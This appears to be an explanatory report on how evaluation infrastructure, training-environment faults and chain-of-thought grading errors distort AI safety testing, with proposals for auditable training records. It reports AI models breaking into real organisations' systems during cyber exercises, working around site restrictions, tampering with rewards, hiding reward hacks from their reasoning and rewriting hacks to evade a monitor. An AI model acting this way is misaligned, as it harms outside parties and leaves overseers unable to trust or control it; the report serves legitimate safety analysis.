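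Segato recommends setting the kill threshold above the guaranteed amount, but low enough that scores at the two levels differ by no more than chance. A threshold of three times the recommended amount met that test for Terminal-Bench 2.0. The limits for Terminal-Bench 4.0 were later set by the same method, and it had fewer timeouts and errors than the previous version. Segato also advises readers to distrust leaderboard gaps below 3 points unless the evaluators have documented and matched their setups.

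Chance alone can produce gaps of that size. Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus collected 60,000 attempts at problems from SWE-bench Verified, a checked subset of SWE-bench, for *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*. Scores based on one attempt per problem varied by 2.2 to 6.0 points, depending on the run. The standard deviation exceeded 1.5 points even at temperature zero, where rounding differences can still change a model's output. Averaging more runs reduces this variation but doesn't correct for a memory limit that is the same in every run.

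Evaluators also have to decide what to do with tasks that their infrastructure can't run. When OpenAI reported results for GPT-4.1 in 2025, it left out 23 of the 500 SWE-bench Verified problems because their solutions wouldn't run on its systems. If a model solves 60% of the other 477, its score on all 500 could be anywhere from 57.2% to 61.8%, depending on how many of the missing problems it would have solved. An evaluator could report that range instead of a single figure, and for a dangerous ability the upper end is the more cautious estimate.

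### Whether the same problems affect safety tests

Segato's results come from coding tasks and Claude models, so they don't directly measure errors in safety tests. In an article about flawed coding benchmarks, OpenAI warned that bad evaluations can misrepresent safety cases, which are developers' arguments that a model is safe enough. That concern is reasonable, but the warning isn't a measurement of errors in safety tests either.

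Tests of hacking ability are the most likely to share these problems, because they use the same kind of containers, limits and graders. A single attempt can also take much longer. If an attempt had a 1% chance of crashing each hour, a 34-hour attempt would crash 29% of the time. Infrastructure errors would therefore hide far more of a model's ability on long tasks than on short ones, and evaluators would worry most about a model that could carry out a long attack unaided.

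The right memory limit also depends on the purpose of the test. Segato wants a moderate limit because unlimited resources can make a task easier than its designers intended. But a real attacker could rent a large machine, so safety evaluators have good reason to include a test with generous limits. They need to know if a model can break into a simulated network only when it has plenty of memory.

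A test of whether a model refuses a single dangerous question is less exposed to infrastructure failures because it has no container that could run out of memory, although a faulty server or grader could still spoil it. Tests of misbehaviour give a model an opportunity to cheat or sabotage something. If the container crashes before the opportunity arises, the transcript contains no misbehaviour, and a careless evaluator may count the run as a good result.

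### When the model server is at fault

A test can also mislead if the servers aren't running the model properly. Anthropic's *A Postmortem of Three Recent Issues* (2025) describes three bugs that intermittently made Claude's answers worse in August and early September 2025. According to The Decoder's *Anthropic explains recent Claude quality drop*, some requests went to the wrong servers, some answers contained odd characters or broken code, and the system chose lower-quality responses too often. Anthropic said it had not reduced quality on purpose to cope with demand.

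Users noticed the problem before Anthropic understood it. The company's status updates, *Model output quality* (2025), show that engineers had identified the causes by 12 September, more than a month after the first bug appeared.

Anthropic gave several reasons why its evaluations had missed the bugs. Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes, so a bad response doesn't always make it fail a task. The bugs had different symptoms on different hardware, which made the complaints look contradictory. Privacy rules also limited engineers' access to the conversations users complained about.

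Averages can hide this kind of fault too. The misrouting bug initially affected 0.8% of requests to the model Claude Sonnet 4, and 16% in its worst hour. If a misrouted request were 20 percentage points less likely to succeed, the average score would fall by 0.16 points at first, which few evaluations could detect, and by 3.2 points at the peak.

Outside evaluators who tested Claude through the public service in those weeks may have measured a mixture of the intended model and a degraded one. A lab can reserve servers for its own tests, but Segato points out that outsiders can't easily do this. Even then, customers may not get the behaviour the lab measured, since Anthropic serves Claude on three kinds of hardware. An evaluation report therefore needs to say which snapshot was tested and describe the servers it ran on.

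### Simulated tests with a real internet connection

In 2026, a fault in test infrastructure led Anthropic to stop some of its safety testing. The tests were capture-the-flag exercises, in which a model has to find hidden data on a fictional organisation's network. Anthropic's prompts told Claude that it was in a simulation and had no internet access. But because of a misunderstanding with Irregular, the company that had built the exercises, the machines were connected to the internet. In a few runs, Claude gained unauthorised access to real organisations' systems.

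Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) says that the company began reviewing its transcripts and stopped all its cybersecurity evaluations on 23 July, after OpenAI disclosed the breach of Hugging Face. Anthropic found six runs, out of 141,006, in which Claude had entered outside systems. The search missed some transcripts, and in August Anthropic found another case from January, which meant that nobody had noticed the open connection for about half a year.

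In two of the first three incidents, Claude had trouble reaching the fictional target before it turned to real systems. A score sheet would have recorded only that Claude failed to find the hidden data, although the exercise may have been broken. Anthropic now advises its partners to confirm that every exercise is solvable, because agents often look for other ways to finish a task when the target is offline.

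Anthropic also changed its mind about how much the models were to blame. In July it considered the incidents closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure, because Claude had been given false information about its environment. In September, after closer study, it concluded that Claude had been too quick to dismiss evidence that the systems were real and had pursued its task recklessly. Researchers had rerun parts of one transcript with stronger hints that the environment was not a simulation. The model, Claude Mythos 5, still took harmful actions and stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous.

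The network fault and the model's behaviour both contributed to the incidents. Anthropic believes that the incidents wouldn't have happened if the machines had been isolated as planned. But the fault also exposed behaviour that Anthropic's ordinary tests had missed, because they had never combined mixed signals about whether the environment was real with a task that had no permitted solution. Anthropic has since built a simulation of this situation, in which Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in about 80% of runs and two newer models did so in about 30%.

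According to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), internal and external cybersecurity evaluations were running again by 31 August, at most 39 days after they stopped. Anthropic had moved high-risk tests to better isolated machines and added monitoring that can end a run automatically. It also asked partners to check the network settings before every evaluation and to tell models explicitly which systems they may access.

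In a second case, the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, had given Mythos 5 internet access on purpose rather than through a misconfiguration. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that the model went beyond the intended scope in nine of 43 runs, with effects on real people and organisations. The institute no longer provides internet access by default in its cybersecurity tests.

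In October the restrictions spread beyond cybersecurity. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes cases in which Claude, for example, submitted a sensitive form on a real website or worked around a restriction to reach data. The company considered these cases much less serious than the earlier incidents but still cut off live web access for its internal evaluations (Southern, *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests*, 2026). Dmytro Syzov (2026) reports on the Ukrainian site InternetUA that the suspension covers all internal evaluations and will last until Anthropic is confident that it can monitor its agents.

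Evaluators can replace live websites with saved or simulated ones, but a model may behave differently if it suspects they aren't real. In Anthropic's simulated version of the July incident, the newer models took harmful actions only after stating that the environment was simulated. The company is therefore cautious about applying those results to the real world. Syzov adds that Anthropic still considers its alignment training insufficient for web search and computer use, which are hard to test realistically without the live web.

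These pauses reduced safety testing. They happened because the test environments weren't secure enough, and Anthropic doesn't attribute them to a shortage of accelerators or a delayed training run.

### Faulty environments in training

Reinforcement learning uses environments much like those in evaluations, and a fault there can change the model. If a grader accepts a trick as a correct solution, training rewards the model for using the trick. In April 2026, Anthropic stopped all changes to its training environments for about a month to overhaul them. It flagged more than 10% of the environments in use for problems such as exploitable graders, broken tasks and misconfiguration.

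To find out what such faults can do, Anthropic trained a model on 80 real environments that allowed cheating. In simulated tests, the model was willing to break out of its test environment, attack other systems and tamper with its own reward. The same model before this training and several public Claude models misbehaved less. The experiment shows that faulty environments can cause serious misbehaviour, but it used a much higher concentration of them than normal training would, so it doesn't measure how much harm a 10% share does. Anthropic suspects that flaws in its training environments contributed to the July incidents, but it hasn't found a single root cause.

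### What evaluations cost and how long they take

The computing for ordinary agent benchmarks is cheap by a large lab's standards. *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (Kapoor and Stroebl, 2025) reports 21,730 attempts with nine models on nine benchmarks for about $40,000, or $1.84 per attempt. The leaderboard has since grown, and *Efficient Benchmarking of AI Agents* (2026) puts the total at about $46,000 for 242 runs, each testing one agent on one benchmark. The median cost of testing an agent on eight benchmarks is roughly $800.

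Raising ETTR from 90% to 97% in the example of the 50-day run would save enough computing time to run the original leaderboard exercise at least 60 times.

Detecting a smaller difference between models costs more because it takes more runs. The formula for comparing two groups of training runs, n ≈ 16(s/e)², also works for repeated tests. With a standard deviation of 1.5 points, an evaluator needs about four runs per model to detect a 3-point difference reliably, and 36 to detect a 1-point difference. On a benchmark with 500 problems at $1.84 per attempt, comparing two models would cost about $7,400 for the 3-point difference and $66,000 for the 1-point difference.

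Broken tasks waste some of this money. Buchanan and colleagues found that 28.8% of the tokens used in failed attempts at the Terminal-Bench tasks they had changed went into work that is solvable in the repaired version.

These prices cover model use but not the people who build environments and read transcripts. They also come from fairly short tasks. In the four cybersecurity incidents that Anthropic described in September, each run took about 10 to 34 hours of active work, so it would have cost far more than $1.84.

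Time can be scarcer than money. Kapoor and Stroebl's harness reduced evaluations from weeks to hours by using hundreds of virtual machines at once, but extra machines can't shorten a single 34-hour attempt. If an infrastructure error ruins that attempt near the end, the evaluator has to wait another 34 hours for a rerun, and a one-week testing period fits only four such attempts in a row.

In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had cut safety testing of new models from months to days, and that some testers had less than a week to test o3. Testers of GPT-4 had six months, and one said that some dangerous abilities were found only after two months. The newspaper attributed the change to competitive pressure, not to late training runs.

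A late training run could shorten testing if the lab kept its release date fixed. If the same 50-day run had an ETTR of 90% when the lab had planned for 97%, it would finish about four days late. That delay would take up more than half of a one-week testing period, but about 7% of a two-month one. If the lab postponed the release by four days, the testers would lose no time. To show which of these happens in practice, a lab would have to publish the planned and actual dates on which training ended, testers received the model, and the model was released publicly.

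## Which safety claims depend on checkpoints and training records

Testers who receive a model before training ends are testing different weights from the ones the public will get. How much this matters depends on what the lab later claims. The table lists four kinds of claim and the evidence each needs.

| Kind of claim | Example | Evidence it needs | What remains if the record is poor |
|---|---|---|---|
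| Finished weights | This snapshot refuses to help make nerve agents | The exact snapshot and tests of it | Most of it, if the tested and released weights match |
| Process | Training never penalised the model's written reasoning | A record of what every grading program could see | The lab's word |
| Cause | Filtering the data removed a dangerous ability | A second run that differed only in the filter | The ability is missing, for unknown reasons |
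| Development | The model began to cheat during reinforcement learning | Snapshots from before and after, in the same lineage | The model cheats now |

Suppose a lab filters its training data and the finished model fails a test of dangerous biology. The test shows that the model lacks the ability, at least with the methods the testers tried. To credit the filter, the lab also has to know that it ran on every file, including any that engineers added after a restart. The lab also needs a comparison model trained on the same remaining documents. If the filtered run skipped some data after a crash, or had a bug like SmolLM3's, that could be why the model lacks the ability.

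Claims about how a behaviour developed during training depend on checkpoints saved close to when it appeared. If a behaviour is absent at 1 trillion tokens and present at 2 trillion, it appeared somewhere in between. If engineers changed both the data and the learning rate in that interval, researchers can't tell which change coincided with the behaviour. Saving checkpoints more often narrows the interval and needn't require many more tests. If the behaviour persists once it has appeared, researchers can test the middle checkpoint, discard the half that can't contain the change, and repeat, which takes about ten tests for 1,000 checkpoints.

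### Whether tests of the finished weights can ignore the training run

There is a good argument that faults during training can't invalidate tests of the finished model. A model's responses depend on its weights, its input, the software that runs it and random token sampling. Two models with identical weights will therefore behave alike, even if one trained smoothly and the other went through fifty crashes and a faulty chip. If a snapshot refused 10,000 test prompts, faults during its training don't change that result.

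The argument works best for abilities that a test has found. If a snapshot writes a working cyberattack, it has that ability whatever the training records show. The argument also works for average behaviour on the kind of prompts the testers sampled, as long as the lab releases the weights they tested.

Most safety claims predict behaviour that nobody has tested. If a model fails on none of 10,000 random prompts, its failure rate is below about 0.03% with 95% confidence. With 10 million similar requests a day, there could still be up to about 3,000 failures a day. A lab has to rely partly on what it knows about the model's training to claim that the true rate is far lower, or that no unusual phrase triggers different behaviour.

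Training history also affects what an evaluation score means. Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026), which assesses the model Claude Mythos Preview, warns that a model trained directly on an alignment evaluation could learn to do well on it in a narrow way. Testers would then measure the score correctly, but it would be weak evidence of how the model behaves elsewhere.

To avoid this, Anthropic keeps three sets of material apart. It uses monitoring and audits as a final check and doesn't train against them. When they reveal a problem, staff build a simple test that recreates it and use that test to compare possible fixes. The training data for the fix comes from a third source. More testing of the finished model can't fully establish whether the three sets stayed apart, because that depends on the process used to develop it.

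Anthropic's overall safety argument uses both kinds of evidence. Its *Risk Report* (2026) claims that the company's training processes were "somewhat unlikely" to have produced unknown, pervasive misalignment, meaning hidden tendencies that the developers didn't intend. A separate claim rests on Anthropic's alignment tests.

An invented example shows how a single training error could undermine both the starting odds and the test evidence. Suppose the training record leads an assessor to put the odds of hidden misalignment at 1 to 99, and a misaligned model is a twentieth as likely to pass the tests as a sound one. After a pass, the odds are 1/99 × 1/20, a probability of about 0.05%. The assessor then learns that training had penalised the model for mentioning bad intentions in its reasoning. The starting odds might worsen to 5 to 95, and because the tests rely partly on reading that reasoning,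 a misaligned model might now be a fifth as likely to pass as a sound one. The odds after a pass are then 5/95 × 1/5, a probability of about 1%. The estimated risk is about twenty times as high, although the weights and test scores haven't changed.

### Three uses of a checkpoint

Labs save checkpoints mainly to recover from failures. Recovery requires the full training state, in a format the job can save and load quickly. A lab usually needs only the newest few checkpoints, although it may need an older one if it discovers silent corruption.

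To find out when a behaviour appeared, researchers need a long series of checkpoints from the whole run, but each one only needs to contain the weights. They need the full training state if they want to branch off from a checkpoint and continue training in a new way.

A checkpoint used in a safety test has to be one exact version that nobody changes afterwards. The lab should keep it, along with the safeguards and the software that ran it, for as long as anyone might want to check the result. Deleting every checkpoint after a week would work well for recovery but would make the other two uses impossible.

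The largest Llama 3 model has 405 billion weights, which take 2 bytes each to store in bfloat16. Storing the full training state takes about 14 bytes per weight: 2 for the weight, 4 for a more precise copy of it and 8 for the optimizer's two running averages.

| What the lab keeps | One copy | 1,000 copies |
|---|---|---|
| Weights only (2 bytes each) | 0.81 TB | 810 TB |
| Weights and optimizer state (14 bytes each) | 5.67 TB | 5,670 TB |

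Saving 1,000 copies of the weights over the 54 days of training that Meta reported on would mean saving one every 78 minutes. At $20 per terabyte a month, roughly what cloud companies charge, storing them would cost about $194,000 a year. Renting Meta's GPUs for those 54 days at $1.50 to $3.00 an hour each would cost $32 million to $64 million, so a year's storage would add between 0.3% and 0.6% to that cost. The copies would take up less than 1% of the space that Google DeepMind needed for Gemma Scope 2.

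Keeping every recovery checkpoint would be much harder. Saving one every 250 seconds, the interval in Meta's planning figures, would produce about 18,700 full checkpoints, or 106 petabytes, in 54 days.

A sensible compromise is to keep 1,000 copies of the weights and 20 full training states, which together take about 920 terabytes. The full states would be 2.7 days apart. To branch from a point between two of them, a researcher would have to load the earlier one and retrain for 1.35 days on average. On 16,384 GPUs, that would cost $0.8 million to $1.6 million, about as much as storing all 1,000 full states for a year. Keeping only 20 therefore saves money if researchers rarely branch from the points in between.

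Old snapshots can also be useful for tests that don't exist yet. *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026) points out that Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro is unusually good at controlling what appears in its written reasoning. Nobody knew this when Google released the model, because the benchmark that measures it came later. Researchers could run the new test because the model was still available, but they can't run it on an intermediate snapshot that a lab has deleted.

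### How one run becomes a branching lineage

Every rollback in a training run creates a branch. Suppose a job saves a checkpoint every 1,000 steps. At step 10,000 the loss starts to rise, so engineers go back to step 8,000, lower the learning rate and continue. The job then saves a second checkpoint for step 9,000, and the released model descends from that one. A researcher who mistakenly uses the first, from the abandoned branch, could date a behaviour to a stage that the released model never went through.

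Ordinary restarts also create branches, usually short ones. When a job repeats the steps it lost in a crash, it may run on different machines and round numbers differently, so the repeated steps can diverge from the originals. Reflection AI's Beam run had 103 recoveries, so its full lineage probably contains dozens of abandoned branches.

Meta made the final pretrained version of Llama 3 by averaging the weights of several checkpoints, so the model's exact weights never existed at any step of training. Researchers who make a claim about how such a model developed have to specify which of the averaged checkpoints they examined.

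The lineage can extend to other models. Early in its training, Mythos Preview learned from transcripts written by earlier Claude models, which had learned the same way from still earlier ones. Some models at the start of that chain had an incentive to keep harmful content out of their reasoning, and Anthropic lists this as the main indirect pressure it knows of on how Mythos Preview reasons. The record of a single run would show that the model trained on old transcripts, but not how the models that wrote them had learned to reason.

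### What outsiders can examine

The best public records come from projects that set out to study training. Pythia, which the research group EleutherAI released in 2023, consists of 16 models with between 70 million and 12 billion weights. EleutherAI published 154 checkpoints for each model, along with tools for reconstructing the order of its training data. For a model of the largest size, the 154 copies of the weights take up about 3.7 terabytes. The Allen Institute for AI's OLMo models come with their training data, code, logs and hundreds of intermediate checkpoints.

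These releases let an outsider check a claim about development by loading an old checkpoint and running the test. Claims about cause are harder to check because someone still has to pay for a second training run. The open models are also much weaker than the leading commercial ones, so they may never show the behaviours that worry safety researchers most.

Companies with closed models disclose far less about training. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 describes the training data as a proprietary mix of public web pages, public and private datasets, and synthetic data, cleaned with methods that include deduplication and classification. An outsider can learn a great deal about how the finished model behaves from the document's more than 190 pages of test results, but can't use it to reconstruct the training run.

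When a company publishes only its final weights, anyone can test them or study them with interpretability tools, and can be sure that two laboratories are testing the same file. But the weights don't show which data was used in training, or when.

### Tests on snapshots that the public never gets

Labs often test snapshots other than the one they release. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 explains that the company usually evaluates several snapshots during training, then bases its final judgement of catastrophic risk on the release candidate and the trend leading up to it. Unless the card states otherwise, its results come from the final snapshot with safeguards.

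Testing checkpoints during training gives a lab time to prepare safeguards if it finds a dangerous ability, and lets outside testers start work well before the release date. Comparing checkpoints also shows how quickly an ability is improving. If scores on a test of hacking ability are still climbing steeply at the last checkpoint, the next model may cross a threshold that this one didn't.

Some tests of dangerous abilities use a "helpful-only" version of the model, which has no safeguards and so rarely refuses. For Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, Anthropic also gave external evaluators versions with and without harmlessness training. The two released products have the same weights but different safeguards, so a reader who knows only which snapshot was tested can't tell what the public can do with the model.

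The practice becomes a problem when a lab presents a result from one snapshot as evidence about another. In April 2025, the Financial Times reported criticism that OpenAI ran safety tests on earlier checkpoints rather than the final models. OpenAI replied that the checkpoints were "basically identical" to what it released. That may have been true, but small differences in weights can still cause large differences in behaviour. Rubey and colleagues found that flipping two bits in a single weight can make a model much easier to attack.

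Later training can also make an early result too pessimistic about the final model. Apollo Research, an outside evaluator, tested an early snapshot of Claude Opus 4 and advised against releasing it because it schemed and deceived too readily, according to Anthropic's May 2025 system card. Anthropic continued training and found that the final model did this much less often. In a 2026 test, researchers gave Claude Mythos Preview a half-finished attempt to compromise research. An earlier checkpoint continued the attempt in 12% of cases and a later one in 7%.

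A lab can check whether the earlier snapshot's result holds for the final one by repeating part of the test on the final snapshot. For a rate near 10%, the variance of one case is about 0.09, so by the formula from the section on repeated runs, reliably detecting a change of 5 percentage points takes about 16 × 0.09/0.05² = 576 cases per snapshot. That many cases is practical for short automated tests but not for a cyberattack exercise that takes 34 hours per attempt. In that case, the lab may have to admit that its result applies only to the earlier snapshot.

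### When graders saw the model's reasoning

Many recent models write out their reasoning, or chain of thought, before they answer. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) reports that reading this reasoning can catch misbehaviour far more effectively than watching only a model's actions and outputs. But a model that is penalised in training for writing about cheating may learn to cheat without writing about it, so several labs have a policy of not training on the reasoning.

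In December 2025, Anthropic (2025) added a paragraph to the Claude Opus 4.5 system card to clarify that it had followed this practice. Four months later, it disclosed that a technical error had let reward code see the reasoning in about 8% of Mythos Preview's reinforcement-learning episodes. The error affected tasks that involved operating a computer through its graphical interface, office tasks, and a small set of science and engineering problems. It also affected Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, which followed Opus 4.5.

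The AI safety organisation Redwood Research describes two other cases at Anthropic in *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* (CoT stands for chain of thought). In the same article, Redwood praised OpenAI for apparently avoiding the problem, but OpenAI later disclosed that it had made a similar mistake.

| Model | What happened | Share of training affected | How it came to light |
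|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | Oversight could see the reasoning, apparently because Anthropic's priorities were unclear | Unknown | Anthropic and METR clarified it in connection with a risk report |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | A technical error near the end of training | Less than 0.01% of samples | Anthropic noticed it |
| Claude Mythos Preview, Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6 | Reward code could see the reasoning | About 8% of episodes | Anthropic disclosed it in its assessment of Mythos Preview |
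| GPT-5.4 Thinking and other OpenAI models | AI graders could see the reasoning | 1.5% of attempts for GPT-5.4 Thinking | OpenAI built an automatic detector and scanned past runs |

Redwood's praise for OpenAI shows how hard it is for outsiders to check claims about how a model was trained. Redwood's staff follow the subject closely and had read examples of OpenAI models openly describing their misbehaviour. Those examples were evidence of how the models behaved, but they didn't rule out an undiscovered error in training.

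### What the errors did to the models

*Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a training run in which Google accidentally let a penalty for taking shortcuts apply to the model's written reasoning. Google measured the effect, and the paper cites the run as an example of why the company doesn't penalise what a model writes in its reasoning.

The run was small and didn't contribute to any released model. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), as quoted by Cheng, states that words related to reward hacking (scoring well by a trick) became 61% less frequent in the reasoning, while features of the answers that suggest hacking became 26% more frequent. The share of hacks that the model didn't mention rose from about 11.2% at the start to about 36.4% by the end.

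These figures measure different things. If the number of hacks also rose by 26%, then 100 hacks at the start, 11 of them silent, would become 126 at the end, 46 of them silent. Silent hacks would have quadrupled, while openly discussed ones would have fallen only from 89 to 80. Most of the 61% drop would then reflect fewer words about hacking rather than fewer openly discussed hacks. A monitor that searched the reasoning for such words would have shown a large improvement while the model was getting worse.

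In a comparable run after Google had hidden the reasoning from the graders, mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant. This is evidence that the penalty caused the change, though the comparison is between individual runs. Google could make this comparison only because it knew which of its runs had exposed the reasoning.

OpenAI investigated its error and found no clear harm. According to Redwood Research's *A review of "Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL"*, seeing the reasoning had no easily measured effect on the graders' scores. A measure of how well a monitor can detect misbehaviour from the reasoning also stayed fairly constant during the affected training. OpenAI retrained one model, GPT-5.4 Instant, to check the effect, and that measure was unaffected. It didn't retrain GPT-5.4 Thinking.

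The reviewer considered this moderately strong evidence, enough to remove about 80% of the added concern about releasing the models. The remaining concern is about effects that would be too rare to show up in an average. Suppose a model mentioned a desire for power in 0.1% of the affected attempts, or 0.0015% of all attempts, and the grader marked those attempts down. (The review gives the second figure as 0.015%, a multiplication error.) Training might teach the model not to mention such a goal while leaving the rest of its reasoning unchanged, so the monitoring score would stay the same. The reviewer estimated a roughly 3% chance that the error had suppressed this kind of evidence.

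The significance of a tiny share depends on the total amount of training, which OpenAI withheld as commercially sensitive. The reviewer guessed 10 trillion tokens. If seeing the reasoning changed the grader's score in 1% of the affected attempts, the changed scores would cover up to 1% × 1.5% × 10 trillion, or 1.5 billion tokens. That might be more reinforcement learning than in almost any published study of how quickly training makes a model's reasoning less reliable as evidence.

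Anthropic doesn't know whether its error significantly affected Mythos Preview's reasoning, though tests provide some indirect evidence. The model still solved mathematics problems when researchers replaced its reasoning with a paraphrase, so it probably wasn't hiding a code in the wording. But in a test where the model had to complete a secret task alongside an ordinary one, its success rate at staying undetected was 3.8% when it had written long chains of thought, compared with about 0% for previous models. Anthropic calls this a modest but notable improvement in controlling what the reasoning reveals. Both the error and the model's greater overall ability could have contributed, and Anthropic would have to repeat the training without the error to separate their effects.

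Even if training never graded the reasoning, the reasoning may not be informative. Training on a model's answers can change how it reasons, and a model can pick up habits from older models' transcripts. Redwood Research suspects that this indirect pressure has affected Claude more than the accidents have. It also notes that Anthropic relied little on readable reasoning in its risk assessments, so the errors didn't undermine the company's main argument that its models were safe.

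### How labs could catch these errors sooner

Redwood Research suggests that someone look at 100 random examples of exactly what the reward code receives. Such an audit is more likely to find an error if the error affects many episodes.

| Share of episodes affected | Chance that 100 random examples include one |
|---|---|
| 8% (Mythos Preview) | 99.98% |
| 1.5% (GPT-5.4 Thinking) | 78% |
| 0.01% (the upper limit for the earlier Opus 4.6 error) | 1% |

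An auditor would need to check about 30,000 random episodes to have a 95% chance of finding an error that affects 0.01% of them. Since such errors often come from particular training environments, it is better to check every environment at least once, including those the lab rarely uses.

An automatic check could work on a much larger scale. A program changes only the reasoning in an episode and runs the grader again. If the score changes by more than the grader's normal variation, the grader probably has access to the reasoning. Redwood estimates that noticing the error in Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6 should have taken a few hours of staff time, and that setting up a process to catch faulty environments fairly reliably before training would have taken one person a couple of weeks. These are an outsider's guesses, but even if they were ten times too low, the work would be small for a company of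 Anthropic's size.

A lab can search saved transcripts for other problems later, but the search is only as good as the lab's detectors. When Anthropic tested a key part of its training monitor on realistic examples of reward hacking, the monitor reliably flagged about 90% of them. Anthropic then had Mythos Preview rewrite hacks that the monitor had caught, with up to ten rounds of feedback from the monitor. About 40% of the rewritten hacks scored too low to trigger a severe warning. Anthropic regards this second test as unrealistically hard, because it doesn't train its models against the monitor. A complete archive would let the company search old episodes again once it has a better monitor.

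### A record that outsiders could check

A useful training record would let a reviewer trace the steps from the raw data to the released weights, including those that went wrong.

| Entry | What a reviewer could find out |
|---|---|
| Code version and settings | Which filters and graders the lab was using at each step |
| Data files and their order | Whether the model saw a document, and when |
| Restarts and rollbacks, with reasons | Which branch led to the released model |
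| Skipped and replayed steps | Whether the model missed some data or saw it twice |
| What each grader received | Whether training could have penalised the reasoning |
| Hash of each checkpoint | Whether the tested and released weights are the same |
| Conditions of each test | Which snapshot, safeguards and servers produced the score |

A hash is a short code that a program computes from a file. With a standard method such as SHA-256, the hash is 32 bytes long however large the file is, and changing one bit of the file gives a different hash. A lab could publish the hash of a tested snapshot without revealing anything useful about its weights. An auditor with access to the released file could later confirm that its hash matches the published one. Customers who use the model only through the lab's servers couldn't check this.

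The lab can also link the entries so that nobody can quietly rewrite the history. For checkpoint k, it computes

h(k) = H(h(parent), c(k), r(k))

Here H is the hash function, c(k) is the hash of the checkpoint file, and r(k) is the record of everything that happened since the parent checkpoint. Altering an early entry changes every later hash, so a lab that publishes the last hash when it releases the model commits itself to the whole history. If a checkpoint was made by averaging others, its hash must include the hashes of all its parents.

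The hashes show that nobody has changed the record since publication, but the lab could have published a false record. An auditor can test for that by picking a random stretch of training, repeating it from its starting checkpoint and comparing the result with the next checkpoint. For a run like Llama 3 divided into 1,000 stretches, repeating ten of them would take about 210,000 GPU-hours, or 1% of the original training. If the lab had falsified 10% of the stretches, the auditor would have a 65% chance of catching at least one. If the lab had falsified 1%, the chance would be about 10%. The comparison is exact only if training is deterministic. Otherwise the auditor has to allow for rounding differences, which could hide a small change.

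Repeating the steps also can't reveal an unintentional mistake in the program. If the reward code had access to the model's reasoning the first time, it will have access again during the audit, and the results will match. To find the mistake, the auditor has to inspect what the graders received, or alter the reasoning and check whether the scores change.

### What the law requires

Current law requires labs to document their models, but in much less detail than a record like this. California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act requires large developers to publish a safety framework and to summarise their assessments of catastrophic risk when they release a new frontier model. It prohibits materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, but exempts statements made in good faith that were reasonable under the circumstances. A lab that wrongly says it never trained on a model's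 reasoning may therefore be within the law if it had good grounds to believe this. Developers may redact trade secrets and security information, but must keep the unredacted text for five years.

The EU's AI Act requires providers of general-purpose models to maintain technical documentation on training and testing, including the methods and main design choices, and to give it to the authorities on request. Companies that sign the accompanying code of practice agree to keep this documentation for ten years after a model goes on the market. Neither the Act nor the code explicitly requires them to keep intermediate checkpoints or a log of restarts.

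Anthropic has a compliance framework for both sets of rules and engages external evaluators under it. Its voluntary Responsible Scaling Policy requires regular risk reports. The public version of the Mythos Preview assessment, which was done under that policy, omits some passages to prevent misuse or protect commercial secrets. Technical staff and some external reviewers can read these passages, and the company asks the reviewers whether the omissions are appropriate.

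### Cost, secrecy and security

Storing checkpoints costs little compared with training. Engineers' time costs more, because someone has to design the training record, make every restart write to it and keep it working as the program changes. A lab that already traces its restarts to find faults, as ByteDance does, has much of this in place. A lab that relies on chat messages and staff memory would have to start from scratch, and its staff might reasonably prefer to spend the time testing the model.

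Secrecy is a more serious problem. The order and mixture of the training data are among a lab's most valuable secrets, and the log of a run would reveal much about its methods. A lab can avoid most of this problem by publishing hashes and showing the details only to a trusted reviewer, but readers then have to trust the reviewer. OpenAI's case suggests that this can still help. The company showed an early draft of its findings to Redwood Research, whose reviewer struggled to evaluate key claims because crucial facts were missing. Redwood reports that OpenAI then answered all of the most important questions but kept the scale of the training secret.

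Checkpoints also create a security risk, because each one is a copy of the model that someone could steal. A thief who wants the most capable model would take the final weights, so hundreds of weaker snapshots from earlier in training add little danger. Late snapshots from before safety training and helpful-only versions add more, because they may be nearly as capable as the released model and refuse far less. Researchers also need these most to find out what safety training changed. A lab could encrypt these few snapshots, store them offline and require two people to approve each use, though this would slow the research.
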